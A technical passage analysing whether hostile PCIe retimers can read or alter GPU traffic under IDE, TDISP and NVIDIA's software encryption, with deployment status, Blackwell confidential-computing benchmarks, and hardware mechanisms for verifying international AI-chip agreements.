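The forged report may be the worse of the two for a customer with a GPU. The customer checks the report, accepts the VM and sends it the key to an encrypted model. The VM then attaches a genuine GPU through TDISP and opens a genuine IDE stream. Every MAC is valid, and a retimer on the link reveals only traffic patterns. But the attacker controls the software at one end of the link, so they already have the model.

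IDE protects packets between two ports and has no control over the data before encryption or after decryption. As Makaram and Harriman put it, "IDE is just protecting the connection." It also can't protect data from someone who has been given the keys. Makaram and Harriman note that engineers who test an encrypted link need a way to give their analyser the keys, for example by agreeing on debugging keys in advance. If those keys still worked in a production server, an interposer that had them could read all the traffic on the link.

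*DDRop* requires both control of the host's software and a brief visit to install the board. Someone who has only tampered with a retimer at the factory does not have that software control, so *DDRop* cannot easily replace every retimer attack. For an attacker who can meet both requirements, however, the memory bus now looks like a much better target than an IDE link. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

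The GPU's end of the link is harder to attack in this way. An H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor chip, so it has no removable module or exposed bus. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package from their threat model, and note that such attacks would probably destroy the chip.

### Capabilities of a hostile retimer

The table assumes a purpose-built retimer, uncompromised endpoints and a Selective stream that covers the sensitive traffic. It also assumes that both ports and the host software have the fixes for the 2025 flaws. A stock retimer with altered firmware may be able to do much less.

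| Capability | No protection | IDE alone | IDE with TDISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Yes | Only in packets outside the stream | Only in packets outside the stream, which must not carry the VM's private data |
| Alter data | Yes | Only in packets outside the stream | Only in packets outside the stream; changes to locked settings cause ERROR |
| Inject packets | Yes | Only packets without IDE, which the device may accept | Not into protected memory |
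| Reorder packets | Yes | Only where PCIe allows it, or outside the stream | Same as IDE alone |
| Replay packets | Yes | Only packets outside the stream | Only packets outside the stream, and not into protected memory |
| Observe patterns | Yes, along with the contents | Yes | Yes, and the T bit identifies confidential traffic |
| Disrupt the link | Yes | Yes; one altered bit can end the stream | Yes; one altered bit can also end the VM's work on the GPU |

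## Where IDE and TDISP are deployed

IDE and TDISP protect a link only if the processor, the device and the software on both sides use them. Solomon describes TDISP as an optional extension of the PCIe specification. IDE is also optional, so a device can comply with the standard without supporting either.

Five stages separate a written rule from protected data:

- **Specified:** a standards body or chip maker has published the rules.
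- **In silicon:** a chip on sale contains the circuits.
- **Enabled:** production firmware turns the circuits on.
- **Supported:** operating systems and drivers can use the feature.
- **In service:** a server or cloud protects customers' data with it.

In late 2026, processor and GPU makers were at different stages of deploying IDE and TDISP. Many customers could rent a GPU with encrypted transfers, but the configurations NVIDIA documented did not use IDE for that encryption.

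### Intel, AMD and Arm processors

Intel published the TDX Connect architecture in 2023, and its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores have the hardware to support it. When Intel disclosed the 2025 flaws, it had not yet released production firmware, which was to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module.

A Xeon 6 server also needs new enough firmware to use TDX Connect in production. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in June 2026, tested a server with two Xeon 6767P processors and version 2.0.14 of the TDX module. Under Intel's plan, that version was too early for production use of TDX Connect. Other operators may have had newer firmware by then.

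SEV-TIO is AMD's version of TDISP, and AMD's work on it for Linux targets the EPYC 9005 generation. Older EPYC servers can run confidential VMs without it. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 on a host with EPYC 9634 processors, from the previous generation, and report that trusted I/O was disabled or unavailable on their platform. The GPU still worked inside a confidential VM because NVIDIA's software encrypted the transfers.

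Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) provides protected virtual machines on Arm processors, and an extension to it allows devices to be assigned to them. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, which choose the extensions to build, so a particular server chip may not support device assignment. This matters for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Arm-compatible Vera processors, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The article also describes a smaller eight-GPU platform, HGX Rubin NVL8, for servers with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make.

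### Software encryption on Hopper GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Without TDISP, a GPU cannot access a confidential VM's private memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the VM and GPU instead exchange encrypted data through bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory that the hypervisor can also read.

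Loading part of a model takes these steps:

1. NVIDIA's driver in the VM opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware and agrees on a shared secret.
2. The VM checks the GPU's attestation before it allows any programs to run.
3. The driver encrypts a piece of the model with AES-GCM and puts the result, with its MAC, in a bounce buffer.
4. The GPU fetches the encrypted piece over PCIe.
5. An engine inside the GPU checks the MAC, decrypts the piece and stores it in protected GPU memory.

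Results return through the same steps in reverse. According to Gu and colleagues, the command channel and the memory transfers use separate session keys, which the driver and the GPU derive from one master secret.

The session resembles the setup for IDE, in which the TSM installs keys in the PCIe ports. With bounce buffers, however, the driver and the GPU's internal engines each hold a copy of the keys. The ports have none, and they send ordinary PCIe packets containing encrypted data.

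A hostile retimer therefore cannot read a model that the driver sends this way, even though the link has no IDE. Changed or replayed messages fail the MAC check, much as they do with IDE. The 2020 Hermes attack, which copied a model's weights from a bus recording, would not work against these transfers.

The two methods still leave a retimer with different opportunities:

| | Bounce buffers | IDE with TDISP |
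|---|---|---|
| Where the host encrypts | In the VM's software | In the root port |
| What one MAC covers | One encrypted message | One packet or a small group |
| GPU access to the VM's private memory | None | Direct, where the VM has agreed |
| Reads and writes of GPU registers | Ordinary PCIe packets | Protected if assigned to the stream |
| Pointers to the next command | Partly in plaintext | Protected on the link |
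| Packet headers | Readable | Readable, apart from any hidden address bits |

The rows on registers and pointers matter most. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. That claim is too broad, because Gu and colleagues found plaintext pointers and readable control registers on the H100. A retimer able to edit packets might exploit these.

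Each H100 must be in confidential mode for any of this to apply. Lenovo Press shows an administrator turning the mode on for every GPU with an NVIDIA tool. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can store the setting in its EEPROM, and a change takes effect at the next reset. A server whose GPUs all support the mode may therefore send everything in plaintext because nobody has turned it on.

### "Protected PCIe" is not IDE

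NVIDIA has a second mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers, called Protected PCIe. Like ordinary confidential mode, it uses bounce buffers between processor and GPU (NVIDIA, 2025), although its name suggests link encryption in the PCIe ports. It differs in assigning all eight GPUs, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential VM.

Traffic between the GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted in this mode. NVIDIA cites performance as the reason and extends attestation to the switches as well as the GPUs. A PCIe retimer does not carry this traffic, so an attacker who controls one cannot use it to read the plaintext. An attacker who could tap the GPU board itself would have a better chance of doing so.

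As of August 2025, the mode also did not support replacing keys during a session. NVIDIA warned that someone with physical access could passively record the encrypted data and try to break it or the key. A hostile retimer could do the recording, but breaking sound AES-GCM encryption is far beyond a chip in the link. A more practical problem was that a transfer channel could run out of nonces, which would crash the application. NVIDIA's remedy was to shut down the VM and restart it with new keys, whereas IDE ports can change keys without stopping.

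### What NVIDIA documents for Blackwell

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can in principle use standard IDE. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP with IDE as an alternative to software encryption when the server has a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU, and supported firmware and drivers. They give no such alternative for Hopper. Any PCIe switch on the path must also pass IDE traffic through, and an operator who checks only the processor and GPU may overlook this.

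In the same white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that systems with B100 or B200 GPUs and compatible processors can use inline encryption "in the future", and that this is faster because data no longer has to pass through shared memory. This probably means that the GPU has the circuits but NVIDIA had not yet enabled them for general use in August 2025.

NVIDIA's release notes from that month support this reading. They list one supported confidential mode for the B200, "Single GPU Passthrough with a Bounce Buffer", as generally available. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has the same mode. For AMD hosts, the notes require Linux 6.11 or later, and 6.11 is older than the first Linux release with IDE support. An operator could therefore meet NVIDIA's requirements with software that could not set up IDE.

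Some parts of the stack then improved. The August 2025 release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. The June 2026 benchmark ran models across eight B200s in one VM, with the NVLink traffic between them encrypted. It used driver 595.71.05, which NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) dates to 28 April 2026.

The link to the processor had not changed in the same way. The benchmark still found bounce buffers between the VM and the GPU, and it describes hardware and driver support for TDISP as not yet shipping on that stack. The encrypted PCIe link mentioned in its introduction means encrypted data on the link. As of June 2026, the best public evidence from a working Blackwell server is that processor-to-GPU traffic did not use standard IDE. A later driver, or a different processor and firmware, could change this.

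### The cost of encryption on a Blackwell server

The benchmark, by the company Confidential.ai, compared confidential and ordinary operation on one host with eight B200s. Each pair of runs used the same disks, model files and GPUs, and differed only in the GPU's confidential mode setting and whether the virtual machine used TDX. The team rebooted the server between runs because leftover GPU state had once made a 2 percent slowdown look like 16 percent.

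Bulk copies slowed most. In one test, data copied to the GPU at 51.6 gigabytes per second without protection and 3.5 with it. In another, large protected transfers reached just under 10. At 10 gigabytes per second, sending a 140-gigabyte model to a single GPU takes 14 seconds instead of about 3. Adding processor threads did not help, because each GPU's secure session runs on one core. With 16 threads, copies to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Several GPUs can still load in parallel, since each has its own session.

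Slow loading matters little for a server that then runs for days. Answering prompts involves much less data, but the processor has to submit work to the GPU repeatedly over an encrypted command channel. The time for one submission rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

That difference explains the result for a 9-billion-parameter model that was answering eight requests at once. The serving software made about 185 submissions for each step, in which every request gains one token:

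185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. Adding 2.27 milliseconds gives 6.78, close to the 6.79 measured with protection. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The encryption itself used only 0.5 percent of processor time, and the delay came from the number of separate operations.

Software can avoid much of this slowdown by using CUDA graphs, which let the processor submit a whole group of GPU operations at once. In an artificial test with 181 operations per step, separate submissions with protection took 2.41 times as long as without it, while a single graph took only 1.04 times as long.

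A second delay comes from copying each new token back to the processor. Ordinary serving software does this while the GPU works on the next token, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. For another small model, Qwen3-8B, the wait cut throughput by 34 to 39 percent. The team moved the copy to a separate worker thread, which reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

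| Workload | Loss of speed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified serving software | 34–39% | Waiting for copies over PCIe |
| One GPU, modified software, varying number of requests | Within measurement noise | – |
| One GPU, modified software, varying lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Larger copies over PCIe |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% | NVLink encryption |
| Eight GPUs, same model | 2.8–3.6% | NVLink encryption |
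| Training on eight GPUs | About 10–13% in the better configurations | NVLink encryption |

The four- and eight-GPU serving figures are for answers of 2,048 tokens. In a separate series on eight GPUs, the overhead was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens. The paper's headline overhead of 1 to 3 percent therefore applies to well-tuned servers that generate fairly long answers. Most single measurements varied by about two percentage points between runs, so small differences mean little.

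IDE, which encrypts traffic in the PCIe port hardware, would speed up copies and could remove the wait for each token. It would not reduce the overhead of encrypting NVLink, which dominates when a model runs on several GPUs. An operator with modified software and a large model might gain only a percent or two from IDE, so speed alone gives little reason to switch. The better reasons are protection for commands and registers, and direct connections between GPUs and network cards.

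The team measured only performance, so the 3 percent overhead does not show whether the protection withstands an attack.

### Network cards

Large AI jobs often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the processor's memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing, and it was still blocked in the June 2026 benchmark. Without it, data for another server has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU.

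This affects a common way of serving language models, in which one group of GPUs processes prompts and another generates answers. The first group has to send its intermediate results to the second, usually by RDMA. The benchmark paper says this transfer is likely to be harder under confidential computing but does not measure it.

TDISP could restore the direct route if the platform supported it for both the GPU and the network card. With support on the GPU alone, the network card would remain outside the VM's protection. NVIDIA documents SPDM attestation for several of its ConnectX adapters, but a card that can prove its identity and firmware may not be able to encrypt PCIe packets, so a buyer has to ask about IDE and TDISP separately.

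### Linux support

KernelNewbies (2026) lists PCIe link encryption and device authentication among the main new features of Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026. This version includes infrastructure that different processor makers can share and AMD's code for setting up encrypted links.

KernelNewbies describes the purpose as encrypting traffic between a confidential VM and a device, and names both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. That is the goal of the whole project and goes beyond what the first release delivers. The developers divided the work into four phases:

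| Phase | What it adds | Effect on a hostile retimer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. IDE | The host sets up an encrypted link | Cannot read or change traffic in the stream |
| 2. TDISP | The device locks its configuration, and the VM inspects and accepts it | Forged changes to locked settings stop the device |
| 3. Protected memory access | The VM and the device can reach each other's private memory | No route left through plaintext shared buffers |
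| 4. Device attestation | The VM gets the device's certificates and measurements | Harder to pass off a substituted device |

The first phase concerns only the host, so it can already help companies that trust their own host software, but cloud customers also need the later phases.

In the first phase, the host's security processor authenticates the device before installing the IDE keys. A VM gets its own means of checking the evidence only in the last phase. Before then, it depends on the host side for the identity of its device.

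AMD posted patches for the second phase in February 2026. Intel's patches for TDX Connect followed in March, and developers were still reviewing them in July. Reviewers may change or reject posted patches, so neither set is evidence that a released kernel had the feature. Linux distributions can also add such patches to their own kernels before the main project accepts them, so an operator needs to check the particular kernel and not just compare its version number with 6.19.

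Kernel support lets software turn on IDE but does not turn it on by itself. NVIDIA's driver, the GPU's firmware and the TDX module must also support IDE. In the Blackwell benchmark, for example, the GPU still used bounce buffers even though the host ran Linux 7.0.9, which is newer than 6.19.

### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal for customers who rent a whole server without a virtual machine. According to Sina's news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets developers of frontier AI models run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers or other companies. The developers manage their own software, while hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect models and data in memory and during execution.

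NVIDIA now offers confidential computing on bare metal, in virtual machines, and in containers under Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Sina reports that NVIDIA also supports it on the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and on two eight-GPU systems with x86 processors, HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8.

Sina's account does not cover PCIe, IDE or TDISP. "Hardware isolation" could refer to protections inside the processor and GPU, to encryption on the links, or to both. The announcement is therefore weak evidence about whether traffic through retimers is protected, which probably depends on the machine.

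In a Grace Blackwell rack, the main traffic between processor and GPU uses NVLink-C2C, so a PCIe retimer could not observe it whether or not NVIDIA had enabled IDE.

The question applies more directly to the Rubin NVL8 systems, because Intel or AMD processors normally connect to NVIDIA's GPUs over PCIe. If a server maker puts retimers on those links, a customer needs to find out whether the driver encrypts the data, the ports encrypt the packets, or neither does. The customer needs to check this even if the provider's hypervisor is removed, because that eliminates the adversary TDISP mainly protects against but leaves every chip on the link in place.

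A developer considering the service should therefore ask NVIDIA which PCIe traffic it encrypts, where the keys are, and whether control registers and commands have the same protection as model weights.

### Cloud services

Customers can already rent GPUs with NVIDIA's confidential computing. Sina reports that CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support it, and that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max instances, which use GB300 NVL72 racks. Cohere, which develops language models, plans to use the bare-metal version in its Model Vault service.

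Companies can also buy the technology for their own data centres. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo offer it in certified systems, according to Sina. NVIDIA says that it is available across HPE's AI Factory products through HPE's services, and that HPE's ProLiant Compute DL380a server is certified for it.

None of these announcements shows that a GPU is attached through TDISP. "Confidential GPU" accurately describes an H100 with software encryption, and a provider could use the same name for later hardware with IDE. Public descriptions show that NVIDIA's confidential computing has reached the "in service" stage, but not that TDISP-attached GPUs have.

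PCIe compliance does not guarantee that a server supports IDE or TDISP, because both are optional. NVIDIA's certification of a server for confidential computing is more specific, but a certified server may use bounce buffers instead of IDE. A buyer who needs IDE should name it in the contract, specify a Selective stream between the processor and each GPU, and ask for test results from the exact combination of processor, switch, GPU and firmware.

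### How a customer can check the link

On a server with TDISP, a confidential VM can query the TSM to check whether the TSM installed the stream's keys and whether the device is in the RUN state. This is the strongest available check because the TSM is already part of the VM's trusted computing base, and neither the hypervisor nor a retimer can forge its response.

Host administrators can also read the IDE status register on each port, and Linux lists established streams under the host bridge, the part of the processor where its PCIe links start. These tools help find faults but are less reliable against an attacker, because reads of a device's registers may cross the link unencrypted. A retimer could then alter the response to show an active stream where there is none. The root port's own register is more reliable because the read does not cross the link, but a tenant usually has to trust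 the provider to report its value accurately.

NVIDIA's attestation shows that a GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and is in the right mode. NVIDIA notes, for example, that a GPU in developer mode fails attestation. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks work until the user or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready. But a B200 that passes these checks may be using bounce buffers, so passing does not show that IDE is on.

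A customer can detect the software method from inside the VM by watching calls to the decryption library during a large copy, as in the benchmark. If the calls handle as much data as was copied, software is handling the encryption. A large copy that runs at only about 10 gigabytes per second on a PCIe 5.0 x16 link also suggests software encryption.

A fast copy with no calls to the library could mean either that IDE is working or that the data is crossing the link in plaintext. Only the TSM's response, or a trustworthy reading from both ports, can show which is true.

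### Status in late 2026

The dates below are those of the latest evidence for each entry, so a product may have moved on since.

| Technology or product | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IDE | Specified, optional | Late 2020 |
| TDISP | Specified, optional | 2022 |
| Intel TDX Connect on Xeon 6 | In silicon; first production firmware expected with TDX module 2.1; Linux patches under review | July 2026 |
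| AMD SEV-TIO on EPYC 9005 | Link encryption supported in Linux 6.19; patches for TDISP posted | February 2026 |
| Arm CCA with assigned devices | Specified; support depends on the chip maker | – |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | In service with software encryption; no IDE option documented | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA B200 | In service with software encryption; IDE documented as an option but not shipping on the tested Intel server | June 2026 |
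| NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Confidential computing announced; main processor-to-GPU traffic does not use PCIe | October 2026 |
| NVIDIA HGX and DGX Rubin NVL8 | Confidential computing announced; protection of the PCIe link not specified | October 2026 |
| NVIDIA ConnectX network cards | SPDM attestation documented; direct transfers to GPUs blocked in confidential mode | June 2026 |
| Confidential GPU services in the cloud | In service; use of TDISP not documented | October 2026 |

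## When the server's owner is the adversary

IDE and TDISP protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Under proposals to govern AI chips, a regulator or treaty partner would instead have to rely on a chip whose owner may want to break the rules. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the owner the Prover and the other party the Verifier. The rules might limit how many chips may work together, or require owners to report how much computing they do. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the US Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms in exported high-end AI chips, possibly including regular location checks.

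### The tenant and the regulator

A tenant can refuse to send data to a GPU that fails attestation, which leaves the operator with nothing to steal. A regulator has no such data to withhold, so an owner whose chip fails the check can still use the chip to run its own models.

| | Tenant renting a server | Regulator or treaty partner |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The operator | The owner, who may also be the only user |
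| Who chooses the settings | The operator, but the tenant can refuse to send data | The owner |
| Who holds the hardware | The operator; opening the chip is out of scope | The owner, for years; opening the chip is in scope |
| Who checks the attestation | The tenant, before sending data | The regulator, if the owner passes it on |
| If the check fails | The tenant keeps the data | Nothing, unless the chip stops or the regulator can penalise the owner |

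As the row on hardware shows, the tenant's protections cannot simply be reused against the owner. A 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. How much this matters depends on the owner. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid costs to attack firmware or disguise its workloads. A well-funded group might disturb the chip's voltage during a security check, and a state could edit the circuits in a laboratory, though not on thousands of chips.

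TDISP can even work against the regulator. If the owner runs its own confidential VM, the encrypted link keeps everyone else out, including inspectors.

### Encryption that the owner can turn off

IDE is optional, and a GPU works without it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar problem with software that uses a trusted execution environment to record how a developer trained a model. The records are hard to forge, but the developer can run other software that keeps none. Attestation could likewise show that a GPU used IDE for one job, but it could not rule out other jobs run without IDE.

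A rule that depends on encryption therefore binds the owner only if the chip won't work without an approved component at the other end of the link. Standard IDE does not impose this requirement. Even if a GPU required IDE, its owner could connect it to an unapproved processor and get a properly encrypted link, because in Intel's design the GPU does not check the host's identity.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to close both gaps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and shares a tamper-proof enclosure with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out how a group of these devices could connect:

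1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission and receives the public keys of its approved partners.
3. It chooses a random AES-GCM key for its outgoing data.
4. It encrypts this key separately for each approved partner and sends it to them.
5. The partners decrypt the key and load it into their encryption hardware.

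An unapproved chip and any retimer on the way receive only ciphertext. The same method could enforce what Kulp and colleagues call a Fixed Set, a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with each other. But each sender uses the same key for all its partners, so a single compromised partner could read that sender's traffic and forge messages from it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encrypting all PCIe traffic on an H100 would use about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting NVLink traffic would use 3 percent. Replacing existing chips is a larger obstacle than this overhead. The same report estimates that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million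 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Retimers replaced at leisure

A server's owner can take a board to a laboratory, fit a purpose-built retimer and test it for months, while someone tampering with another company's server has to work quickly and avoid leaving traces. The extra time helps the owner little if the chips at both ends of the link require encryption and accept only approved devices, because the retimer still has no key.

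The owner would do better to attack the ends of the link. A substituted retimer holding one GPU's private key could connect an approved chip to unapproved ones. An owner with thousands of GPUs can afford to destroy several while trying to extract a key. Attacks such as DDRop are also easier for an owner because the owner controls the host and has physical access.

A secure enclosure protects the retimers only if it is large enough to contain them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers enclosures from a single chip to a whole rack or more. With a chip-sized enclosure, every retimer is outside, so all traffic leaving the enclosure needs encryption. An enclosure around a server tray would also contain the tray's retimers, but staff could not replace a failed part without opening it.

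*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cameras inside data centres to ensure that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips to evade the rules. A camera could show that someone had opened a server, but would be much less likely to show that a riser card had come back with a different retimer.

### Bandwidth, topology and location

IDE protects the contents of packets but does not limit how many a chip sends, so it could not enforce a proposal Ansari describes to hold chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second of traffic outside an approved group. A retimer could impose a limit by forcing the link down to four lanes at the lowest PCIe speed, which carry about 1 gigabyte per second, but the owner could replace that retimer with one that does not. The limit therefore has to be inside the chip. The H100 already has counters for PCIe and NVLink traffic,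 but Ansari considers them weak evidence when the owner is hostile, because they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

Restricting one kind of connection may only move the traffic to another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an owner barred from using NVLink between certain chips could send the data over PCIe to the processor and on to other chips. This would be slower, and the paper suggests adding delay to PCIe to make it slower still. It also warns that a few compromised devices could carry training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

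Even if nobody evaded a networking limit, it might not prevent large training runs. INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training project that Ansari cites, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. At 1 gigabyte per second, sending a 140-gigabyte model would take about 6 percent of that interval. It is unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with frontier training. Ansari rates networking limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest of four feasibility grades.

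IDE also cannot prove topology, meaning which chips are connected to which. A working stream shows that two ports share keys, but not what else is connected to either port. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's processor can detect its own PCIe and network connections but may not have information about how the rest of the cluster is arranged.

Servers in known places could check the chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A retimer can only add delay, so a hostile one could make the chip seem farther away but not nearer. A delay of 64 nanoseconds in each direction would make it seem at most 19 metres farther away. The test relies on the chip's signature and the server's clock, so it works equally well with or without IDE.

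### A licence that crosses PCIe

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licences. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control some essential function of the chip. A renewal has five steps:

1. A security block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authority, probably through the owner's computers.
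2. The authority signs a licence for that number with its private key.
3. The owner delivers the licence to the chip, in this example over PCIe.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

If the licence relied on IDE instead of a signature, the owner's software could change its term from one day to a year before the root port encrypted it, and the packet would still have a valid MAC.

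A usage report has the same problem in the other direction. If the GPU reports 900 hours of use, IDE protects the figure on its way to the processor, but the owner's software there can change it to 400 before forwarding it to the regulator. If the report were signed inside the GPU, the regulator would detect the change when it checked the signature on receipt.

| What happens to the message | With IDE alone | With a signature and a fresh random number |
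|---|---|---|
| A retimer changes it | The receiving port detects the change | The final recipient detects the change |
| The owner's software changes it | Nobody detects the change | The final recipient detects the change |
| The owner reuses an old message | Nobody detects it, because the old text travels in a new packet | The final recipient detects it |
| Someone blocks it | It does not arrive | It does not arrive, but the allowance runs out or the regulator notices the missing report |
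| The owner reads it | Possible at the processor | Possible, unless the sender also encrypts it for the recipient |

Because the message is signed, its authenticity doesn't depend on the retimer, even on an unencrypted link. Petrie treats everything outside the security block as untrusted. Reusing a licence would work only if a block generated the same random number again. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10⁻²⁵.

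Reports are harder to secure than licences because a chip needs a private key to sign them, and an owner who extracted that key could sign any usage figure. Checking a licence requires only a public key, so the chip holds no secret for the owner to extract. Gu and colleagues describe a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 during manufacture, as part of the system that signs the chip's attestation reports. A valid signature also does not show that the chip counted usage correctly.

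A hostile retimer can still block licences, which would harm an owner who obeys the rules. A saboteur could use retimers in a competitor's data centre to block licences until the chips stopped. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that the owner has time to find another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried by hand. These routes would not help if the hostile retimer were on the GPU's only PCIe link. The owner would then have to replace the retimer or deliver the licence through a separate management connection. The chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever it loses power, so it needs a new licence after every restart.

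### An inspector's device on the link

A verifier might prefer to watch the traffic instead of relying on reports. An inline device such as the DMAArmor filter could do this on an unencrypted PCIe link. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster. They expect taps between servers to be easier to build than taps between individual chips, where the connections are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Recording both directions of even a single PCIe 5.0 x16 link would fill a one-terabyte drive in about eight seconds.

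IDE shuts out an inspector's device just as it shuts out a hostile retimer, since neither has the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys to analysis chips that the owner supervises, if the hardware allows it. This would require changes to the software that installs IDE's keys. The owner would also have to trust the device not to forge packets, because the AES-GCM key that lets it decrypt packets and check their MACs also lets it create valid MACs.

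The inspector's device could instead become an endpoint for both sides, with one encrypted stream to the processor and another to the GPU. Like a switch between two Link streams, it would decrypt every packet and could inspect the contents. A guarantee processor on the chip's only data path is in a similar position. Both parties must trust such a device, and to establish that trust Baker and colleagues suggest open designs, physical scans and dismantling random samples.

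Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a way to postpone decryption. Their gateway, at the edge of a data centre and not on PCIe, computes a hash (a short digest) of all traffic and gives the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks some of them, and the owner must supply matching data to a secure facility. If the traffic is encrypted, the gateway hashes the ciphertext and the owner keeps the session keys for later checks. A fairly small sample is enough. If the owner has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one:

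1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Applying this to IDE would mean storing old keys that Intel's design is meant to keep secret. Cankaya and colleagues also warn that an owner who chooses the keys could hide messages in them, and suggest that both parties generate the keys together. Their gateway lets each side check the other's equipment through passive splitters in optical fibre. On a copper PCIe link, a passive splitter would take several decibels from an already tight loss budget.

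The remaining option, which Baker and colleagues also consider, is to leave confidential computing off in regular operation. The inspector could then read the traffic, but a thief or a foreign intelligence service could also read it through a hostile retimer. An owner with valuable model weights therefore has good reason to refuse.

### How far to trust the chip

Supporters of these proposals do not assume that a chip can resist every attack. Petrie would put so many security blocks on each chip that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari argues that tampering only needs to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive. Baker and colleagues would add other checks, including power measurements, whistleblower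 programmes and staff interviews.

Doubts are strongest about existing chips. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken hardware security features from leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors Petrie allots to each block are enough to include protection against voltage attacks and power measurements. Ansari also expects many countries to reject chips that a foreign authority could disable.

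The passages on interconnects in these reports cover NVLink, network cards, switches and PCIe, but do not discuss retimers. This omission matters little for signed licences and encrypted clusters, which already treat the whole path as untrusted, but it matters more for devices added to existing servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers plugging a guarantee processor into a spare PCIe slot and letting it read the GPU's memory. It warns that a sophisticated owner might falsify those reads because they pass through several components. One of those components could be a retimer built to alter data, so the GPU would need to authenticate the data it returns.
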